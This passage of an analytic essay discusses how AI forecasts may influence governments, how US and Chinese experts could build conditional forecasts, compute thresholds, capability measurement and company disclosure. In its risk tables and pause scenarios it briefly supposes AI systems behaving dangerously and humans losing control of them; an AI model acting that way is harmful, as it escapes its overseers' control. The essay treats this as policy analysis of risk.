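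In the first study, 41 per cent of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent did so with a supposed AI and 15 per cent with a random process. Over the two studies, the supposed AI, which had not actually predicted anything, multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39.

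About 43 per cent of people in the AI groups gave up the dollar. If Box B always held $3, each of them got $3 instead of $4, which lowered average earnings by about 11 per cent. If Box B was always empty, they got nothing instead of $1, which lowered average earnings by 43 per cent.

Some philosophers think that taking only Box B is rational if the predictor is good enough, because your choice is evidence of what it predicted. By this reasoning, if the predictor is right with probability p, taking only Box B earns 3p dollars on average and taking both boxes earns 4 − 3p, so taking only Box B is better only if p is more than two thirds. On average, participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62 per cent of the time, which gives $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both. Participants who took only Box B and those who took both had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy,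 so confidence in the AI cannot fully explain their choices.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each. For half of them, the "AI" always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But accuracy rose only in the group predicted to take both boxes. Box B was always empty for that group, so anyone who took it alone got nothing, and people may have learned to take both boxes just to get the dollar.

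The results transfer poorly to governments. Participants chose alone, for a few dollars, and a prediction about their own behaviour determined their pay. A government has advisers, rivals and much more to lose, and nobody pays it for doing what *AI 2027* predicts. It can also read the forecast before deciding, whereas participants had to guess what the AI had predicted. The third study may be the most relevant to a joint forecast. In it, 303 people considered imaginary situations, such as whether to attend another job interview after a company had predicted whether they would. They gave up the extra option in 37 per cent of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 27 per cent when an AI had, and 11 per cent when nobody had. Expert predictions can therefore affect people's choices, at least in imaginary situations.

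### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation implies something different about what people planned before a forecast came out and what they do when the forecaster changes the date.

| Explanation | Before publication | When the forecast date changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast caused the decision | No plan, or a much weaker one | Readers change their plans |
| The forecast justified the decision | A plan already exists | The plan stays and its supporters find another argument |
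| Both had the same cause | Plans change as the same news arrives | Readers and non-readers change their plans alike |

Historians could check when the idea for the commission's AGI programme first appeared in drafts and which witnesses suggested it. If it appeared before June 2024, Aschenbrenner's essay can at most have strengthened it. To study company spending, they would need budgets and board papers from the weeks before and after each forecast. The hedge fund is easier to study because its investors could say whether they had read the essay and what they would otherwise have done with their money.

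The changes in the AI Futures Project's dates are a natural test of its influence, but most of the April 2026 change came from public evidence about new models, which companies and officials could see for themselves. Part of it came from Kokotajlo's personal judgement. He had thought that AI would need to handle programming tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's engineers, and he lowered this to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If officials cited him and then changed their plans by about as much as this judgement moved his date, that would be fairly good evidence that he had influenced them.

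The game could provide better evidence. Thirty games of 8 to 14 players have room for 240 to 420 people. If more congressional staffers applied than could play, the organisers could choose players by lottery and ask all the applicants, before the game and six months later, whether they would support a pause or more spending. Comparing players with unsuccessful applicants would separate the game's effect from that of the news, which both groups would have seen. The comparison could also show whether rehearsing a race makes people more eager to win it or more willing to stop it.

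To trace the effect in China, researchers would need to know which ministries received translations of the forecasts or the American plan, and what officials there proposed afterwards. Those records are unlikely to become public soon. In the meantime, Chinese safety researchers could say whether their proposals have met more resistance since July 2025, and whether opponents have cited American plans or the chip controls.

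## Whether rivals could agree on conditional forecasts of AI

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2031 doesn't help a government decide whether to limit training runs, because it doesn't show what the limit would change. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that an official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns very little about whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how the date would move under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues had already asked a small panel of experts what the field should work on, and the panel put making forecasts useful for action among its highest priorities.

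Conditional forecasts are also the obvious choice when a forecast's readers decide the outcome. Like climate projections, they would estimate what follows from each choice without predicting which one governments will make, so neither government would make them wrong by reacting to them. This works only if the experts can separate the readers' choices from the consequences of those choices.

### Which inputs depend on the readers

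Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as more robust signals than scaling laws or specific dates. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how easily readers could change the result. Investment would rate poorly if they considered the latter, because a company's board can halve it next quarter. They also point out a circularity, since the companies that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts.

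| Input | Who can change it | How quickly | RAND rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance from a given amount of computing power, with a fixed method | Nobody | Never | Medium |
| World supply of advanced chips | Chipmakers and governments | Years to expand, days to redirect | High |
| Algorithmic progress | Researchers and whoever pays for their experiments | Months | None |
| Spending | Boards, investors and governments | Weeks to months | High |
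| Release of finished models | Companies and regulators | Days | None |
| Regulation | Governments | Days to years | None |

Experts can estimate how many advanced chips the world could make over the next two years, regardless of what governments read in the meantime, because a chip factory takes years to build. But they can't estimate where the chips will go, because a government can change its export rules at short notice.

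Spending is much harder to predict. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That is roughly a 90-fold increase in the annual rate. An expert who understood chips perfectly in 2023 could still have failed to guess that investors would fund such an increase.

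Algorithmic progress is awkward to handle in a conditional forecast because companies only partly control it. They can't guarantee a discovery, but they decide how many researchers look for one and how many experiments those researchers can run.

### Whether computing power can be AI's physics

Many proposals for AI treaties rely on computing power because it seems the most physical of these inputs. Inspectors can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. If training runs of a given size always produced systems of roughly the same ability, governments could treat computing power much as they treat carbon emissions.

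A given amount of computing power produces more capable AI each year because methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth of the computing power to match last year's performance. The climate equivalent would be a tonne of carbon dioxide that warmed the planet six times as much as it did a year earlier because of research the emitters had paid for.

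According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so on these figures algorithms and computing power have contributed about equally. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

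The overestimates are a bad sign for a joint forecast, because training compute was supposed to be easy to measure. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can't tell from the count how much of the chips' time went into one model.

Fixed limits also go out of date. Anthropic described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported a Californian law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the limit tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

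Even with a fixed amount of computing power, a model's capability depends partly on what a company does after pretraining, the main phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

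OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If that happened, the relation between loss and ability would change because companies had agreed to rely on it.

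Some commentators have concluded that treaties based on computing power are already failing. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every data centre large enough to use them. If smaller training runs can produce frontier models, unmonitored data centres may also be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, and that the strongest could still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. A limit on computing power might therefore still apply to the most capable systems, at least for a while.

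Research also needs computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If a treaty halved C and left L unchanged, progress would slow by about 27 per cent, since 0.5^0.45 is 0.73. A company would need about 76 per cent more research labour to make up the difference. AI systems might supply that labour, but they also need chips to run on. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

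However, the two inputs are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, one design saves almost no computing power at 10²⁰ operations but is worth a fourfold increase in computing power at 10²⁵. Experts who tested that design only in small training runs would badly underestimate its value.

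Computing power is more like coal than like atmospheric physics. Governments can limit it, and the limit would probably slow AI down, but the AI capability that a unit of it produces changes within months. A conditional forecast that uses computing power therefore needs to show its date and expire soon after.

### A forecast for each pair of choices

Suppose American and Chinese experts estimate the chance that somebody loses control of a dangerous AI system within five years. They give one figure for each combination of the two countries' choices, without predicting what either government will do. The figures below are invented.

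| | China races | China restrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States races | 30% | 20% |
| United States restrains | 20% | 5% |

If Washington changes its mind after reading the table, a different row applies, and the table is as accurate as before. One country's restraint lowers the risk by 10 points if the other races and by 15 points if the other also shows restraint.

A government would still have to weigh the risk against its position in the race. Suppose it counts falling behind a racing rival and giving up a lead over a restrained one each as a loss of 1. It will restrain alongside its rival if it rates the harm from losing control above 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, but alone only if it rates that harm above 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10. Between those values, it will restrain only if it trusts its rival to do the same, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Although the table can't create this trust,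 it can show both governments that they lack it.

Conditional forecasts of AI depend on what "race" and "restrain" mean. An expert who takes restraint to mean a public statement about responsibility will give a very different figure from one who takes it to mean sealed chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a definition for rules that limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. They want a limit that slows progress even when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and categories that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count some harmless work than miss some that matters, and they treat work that uses little computing power as negligible. The last choice is practical, but it's the riskiest if ideas that take little computing power to develop turn out to drive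 much of the progress.

Defining each option carefully would also stop readers from changing the figures inside each box. If the 30 per cent frightens both governments into doubling their budgets, racing becomes more dangerous than the experts assumed. The experts could avoid this by defining racing as, for example, spending that grows fourfold a year, and restraint as spending that stays flat. A government that doubles its budget on top of the fourfold growth has then picked an option that isn't in the table, and the experts can add a row for it.

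At least one prominent forecast is already conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their forecast covers roughly the top left box, but a government considering a slowdown needs forecasts for the other three.

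### When a pause looks more dangerous than a race

Conditional forecasts can mislead even when the forecasters are honest and every figure is correct. Suppose the world is either alarming, because AI systems are behaving dangerously, or calm. In an alarming world, the chance of serious harm is 0.6 if governments race and 0.3 if they pause. In a calm world, it is 0.1 if they race and 0.05 if they pause. Pausing halves that chance in both worlds.

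But governments mostly pause when they are frightened. Say 90 per cent of pauses happen in alarming worlds, and only 10 per cent of races do. The two forecasts are then:

- given a pause, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275
- given a race, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

A minister who compared the two conditional forecasts would conclude that pausing nearly doubles the danger. This is the same mistake as concluding that hospitals kill people because more people die in hospitals than in hotels. If pauses and races are equally common, then half of all worlds are alarming. Governments that chose without regard to the danger would then face a risk of 0.175 if they paused and 0.35 if they raced.

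Climate modellers set emissions as an input, so they don't have to ask what sort of world would have low emissions or what else would be true of it. AI experts have no comparable model and rely much more on judgement, so when asked to imagine a pause, they are likely to imagine the reason for it too.

The bias can also affect dates. If governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing very fast, the futures without a slowdown are disproportionately ones in which progress was slower. A forecast "given no slowdown" would therefore give later dates than a forecast of what would happen if slowdowns were impossible. Lifland and colleagues' wording could describe either forecast.

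### Remedies from decision markets

Economists know this problem from decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed as a way to get advice from bettors. A company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive could open two markets in its own future share price, one for each choice, and then cancel all bets in the market for the choice it doesn't make. The difference between the two prices is supposed to show which choice is better for the company. But if boards mostly dismiss chief executives after seeing terrible accounts, traders will expect a low share price after a dismissal even when the dismissal helps.

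One remedy is to give the forecasters the same information as the decision-makers and take the forecast just before the decision. If everybody already knows that the world is alarming, the forecasters learn nothing more about it from a decision to pause, and the forecasts are 0.3 given a pause and 0.6 given a race. Rival states would find this hard to arrange, since each decides partly on secret intelligence.

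Another remedy is to make the decision partly at random. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen et al., 2011) shows that a decision maker can reliably reward honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The rewards must also grow as that chance shrinks, so a forecast about an option with a 5 per cent chance pays 20 times as much, if that option is chosen, as it would if the option were certain. No government would decide by lottery whether to pause AI, but one might use a lottery to decide which data centres inspectors visit first. Experts could learn from that how much inspections change companies' behaviour, though they would learn much less about the effects of a pause.

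Experts could also ask about a slowdown whose cause is unrelated to AI's dangers, such as an earthquake that shut the main factories for advanced chips for a year. The earthquake would not be evidence about whether AI systems were misbehaving, so a forecast of what followed should reflect only the effect of having fewer chips. The forecast would not include any effect of a negotiated pause on trust between the two countries, and an earthquake might make them more suspicious.

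For rival states, the most practical remedy is probably to publish a separate table for each kind of world. The experts would have to define in advance what makes a world alarming. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and when it carries out more than half of AI research. One table would cover a world that has passed those thresholds, and another would cover a world that hasn't. A minister could then look up the one that applies and see that pausing helps in both worlds. This would remove most of the bias, although governments might still know something about the danger that the experts did not.

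### Outcomes that both sides could measure

A conditional forecast also needs an outcome that both sides measure in the same way. Climate scientists can use degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent, because no existing scale guarantees that each additional point means the same amount of improvement.

The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures how long tasks take a skilled person, and reports the length of the longest tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time for this length of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Over two years, the length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Experts who agreed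 on everything else could therefore still make forecasts for 2028 that differ by a factor of about six.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included more open-ended work. METR's staff judged new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

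Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern earlier in the year. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

Test results may also differ from what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task AI can complete, based on public test scores, with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle inside Google. These ratios are rough because the comparison mixes different kinds of task, but the gap is large enough that a joint report should include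 it.

American and Chinese experts could still do a good deal together. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so experts from both countries could run the same sealed tests on the same systems. They could also train small models with published methods and compare the results. Each side should use its own data and code, because Soviet scientists who ran an American climate model confirmed much less than they seemed to.

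### Evidence inside companies

In autumn 2026 METR got unusually good access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

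If an American company won't show this evidence to American competitors, it is very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials. Readers who can't see the blacked-out pages have no good way to settle how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. METR guessed about 80 per cent, while Tadepalli puts the share below half, because more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. METR says that even the people who saw the pages found several interpretations plausible.

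METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A joint panel could adopt the same rule, so that its readers would know which conclusions rested on evidence they couldn't see. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's word about an American company. It might trust inspectors from a third country more.

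Companies have also begun to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. It also expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down, which means the figures depend on what companies choose to do.

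OpenAI and Anthropic have also each published the history of their pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for accepting a real competitive disadvantage, but explains that different companies' figures aren't comparable because they use different data and split text into pieces differently. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Even the shapes could be useful for a treaty, since a sudden steepening would be a reason to ask questions, provided the company reported it honestly.

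### Reasons to shade the estimates

Each delegation would like the other country's restraint to look more valuable than its own. In the two-by-two table, American experts might put the risk at 10 per cent when only China restrains and 25 per cent when only the United States does. Chinese experts might reverse those figures. Averaging the two sets of estimates would roughly restore the original table, but it would also encourage both sides to exaggerate more next time.

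The experts could make it harder for delegations to skew the estimates by agreeing on a formula before applying it to either country. They would first estimate the risk when "country X" has, say, five times as much computing power as "country Y" and only one of them shows restraint. A delegation that exaggerated the danger from the leader would then be exaggerating it for whichever country turned out to lead, including its own. This wouldn't work perfectly, because everyone would have a fair idea which country was X.

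Companies have their own reasons to slant their forecasts. A company would normally want a regulatory threshold just above its own models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. People are right to give more weight to advice that goes against the adviser's interests, but this advice also made Anthropic's engineering look good.

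The panel could build a track record, which would help more than good intentions, by starting with small conditional forecasts that come due within months. For example, experts could forecast the score that a published design will reach on a sealed test after 10²⁴ operations of training, and both countries would then run the training. An expert who kept missing in the direction that suited their government would soon be known for it.

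### How often to publish

The IPCC's 2021 assessment of climate physics came eight years after the previous one. AI forecasts go out of date sooner than that. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would overtake human AI researchers, as Lifland and colleagues define it, before 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all thought it likely in 2027, largely because of an assessment METR had published five days earlier. If a panel spent two years drafting a report on AI, its main estimate could be out of date before the report was translated.

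Sarma and colleagues think that even annual reports could be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. But publishing faster can also lead to more errors. Lifland and colleagues warned that their update might contain modelling errors because they had wanted to publish quickly. That risk is reasonable for a blog, whose readers can easily adjust to a correction, but two governments may already have acted on a joint forecast by the time its authors find a mistake.

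It would make sense for the panel to revise its conditional tables once a year and publish measurements, such as test results and chip production, every month or two. A United Nations scientific panel on AI or the International AI Safety Report might host either publication. The panel should fix the publication dates in advance, as statistical agencies do for unemployment figures. If it published only when it had something to report, the announcement of a new report would be enough to start a scare.

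### What the two sides could sign now

American and Chinese experts could probably agree that a given amount of computing power yields more capability every year, and they might give a range for the rate. They could probably also agree that any fixed limit on computing power will therefore weaken unless someone revises it. Both sides can test public models, so they could also agree that AI has improved faster on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement. Agreement on tests and on definitions of restraint would probably be more useful than agreement on these findings, though less exciting.

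They might go a little further and say that AI would progress more slowly if both countries held research computing power flat than if both kept expanding it. Almost any plausible model implies this, but the size of the slowdown depends on how well algorithms could make up the difference, and Tadepalli's exponents are assumptions that a Chinese economist could reasonably reject. Both sides could also admit that nobody knows how to guarantee control of AI far more capable than today's.

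Rival countries could not honestly sign a statement giving a date when AI would take over AI research. They also could not agree on how much AI already speeds up research in each country's companies, because neither would show the other the evidence. It would be just as hard to agree on which country would be ahead after five years of racing, and publishing such an estimate might be unwise, since a country that expects to fall behind has a reason to act early.

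The experts could not agree on the percentages in a two-by-two table either, but they might agree on how some of them rank. Most would probably accept that the risk is higher when both countries race than when both restrain. They would disagree about the two boxes in between. Some American experts would say that a careful American leader makes the world safer than a close race does, and some Chinese experts would say the same about China. No test on a public model will settle that disagreement.
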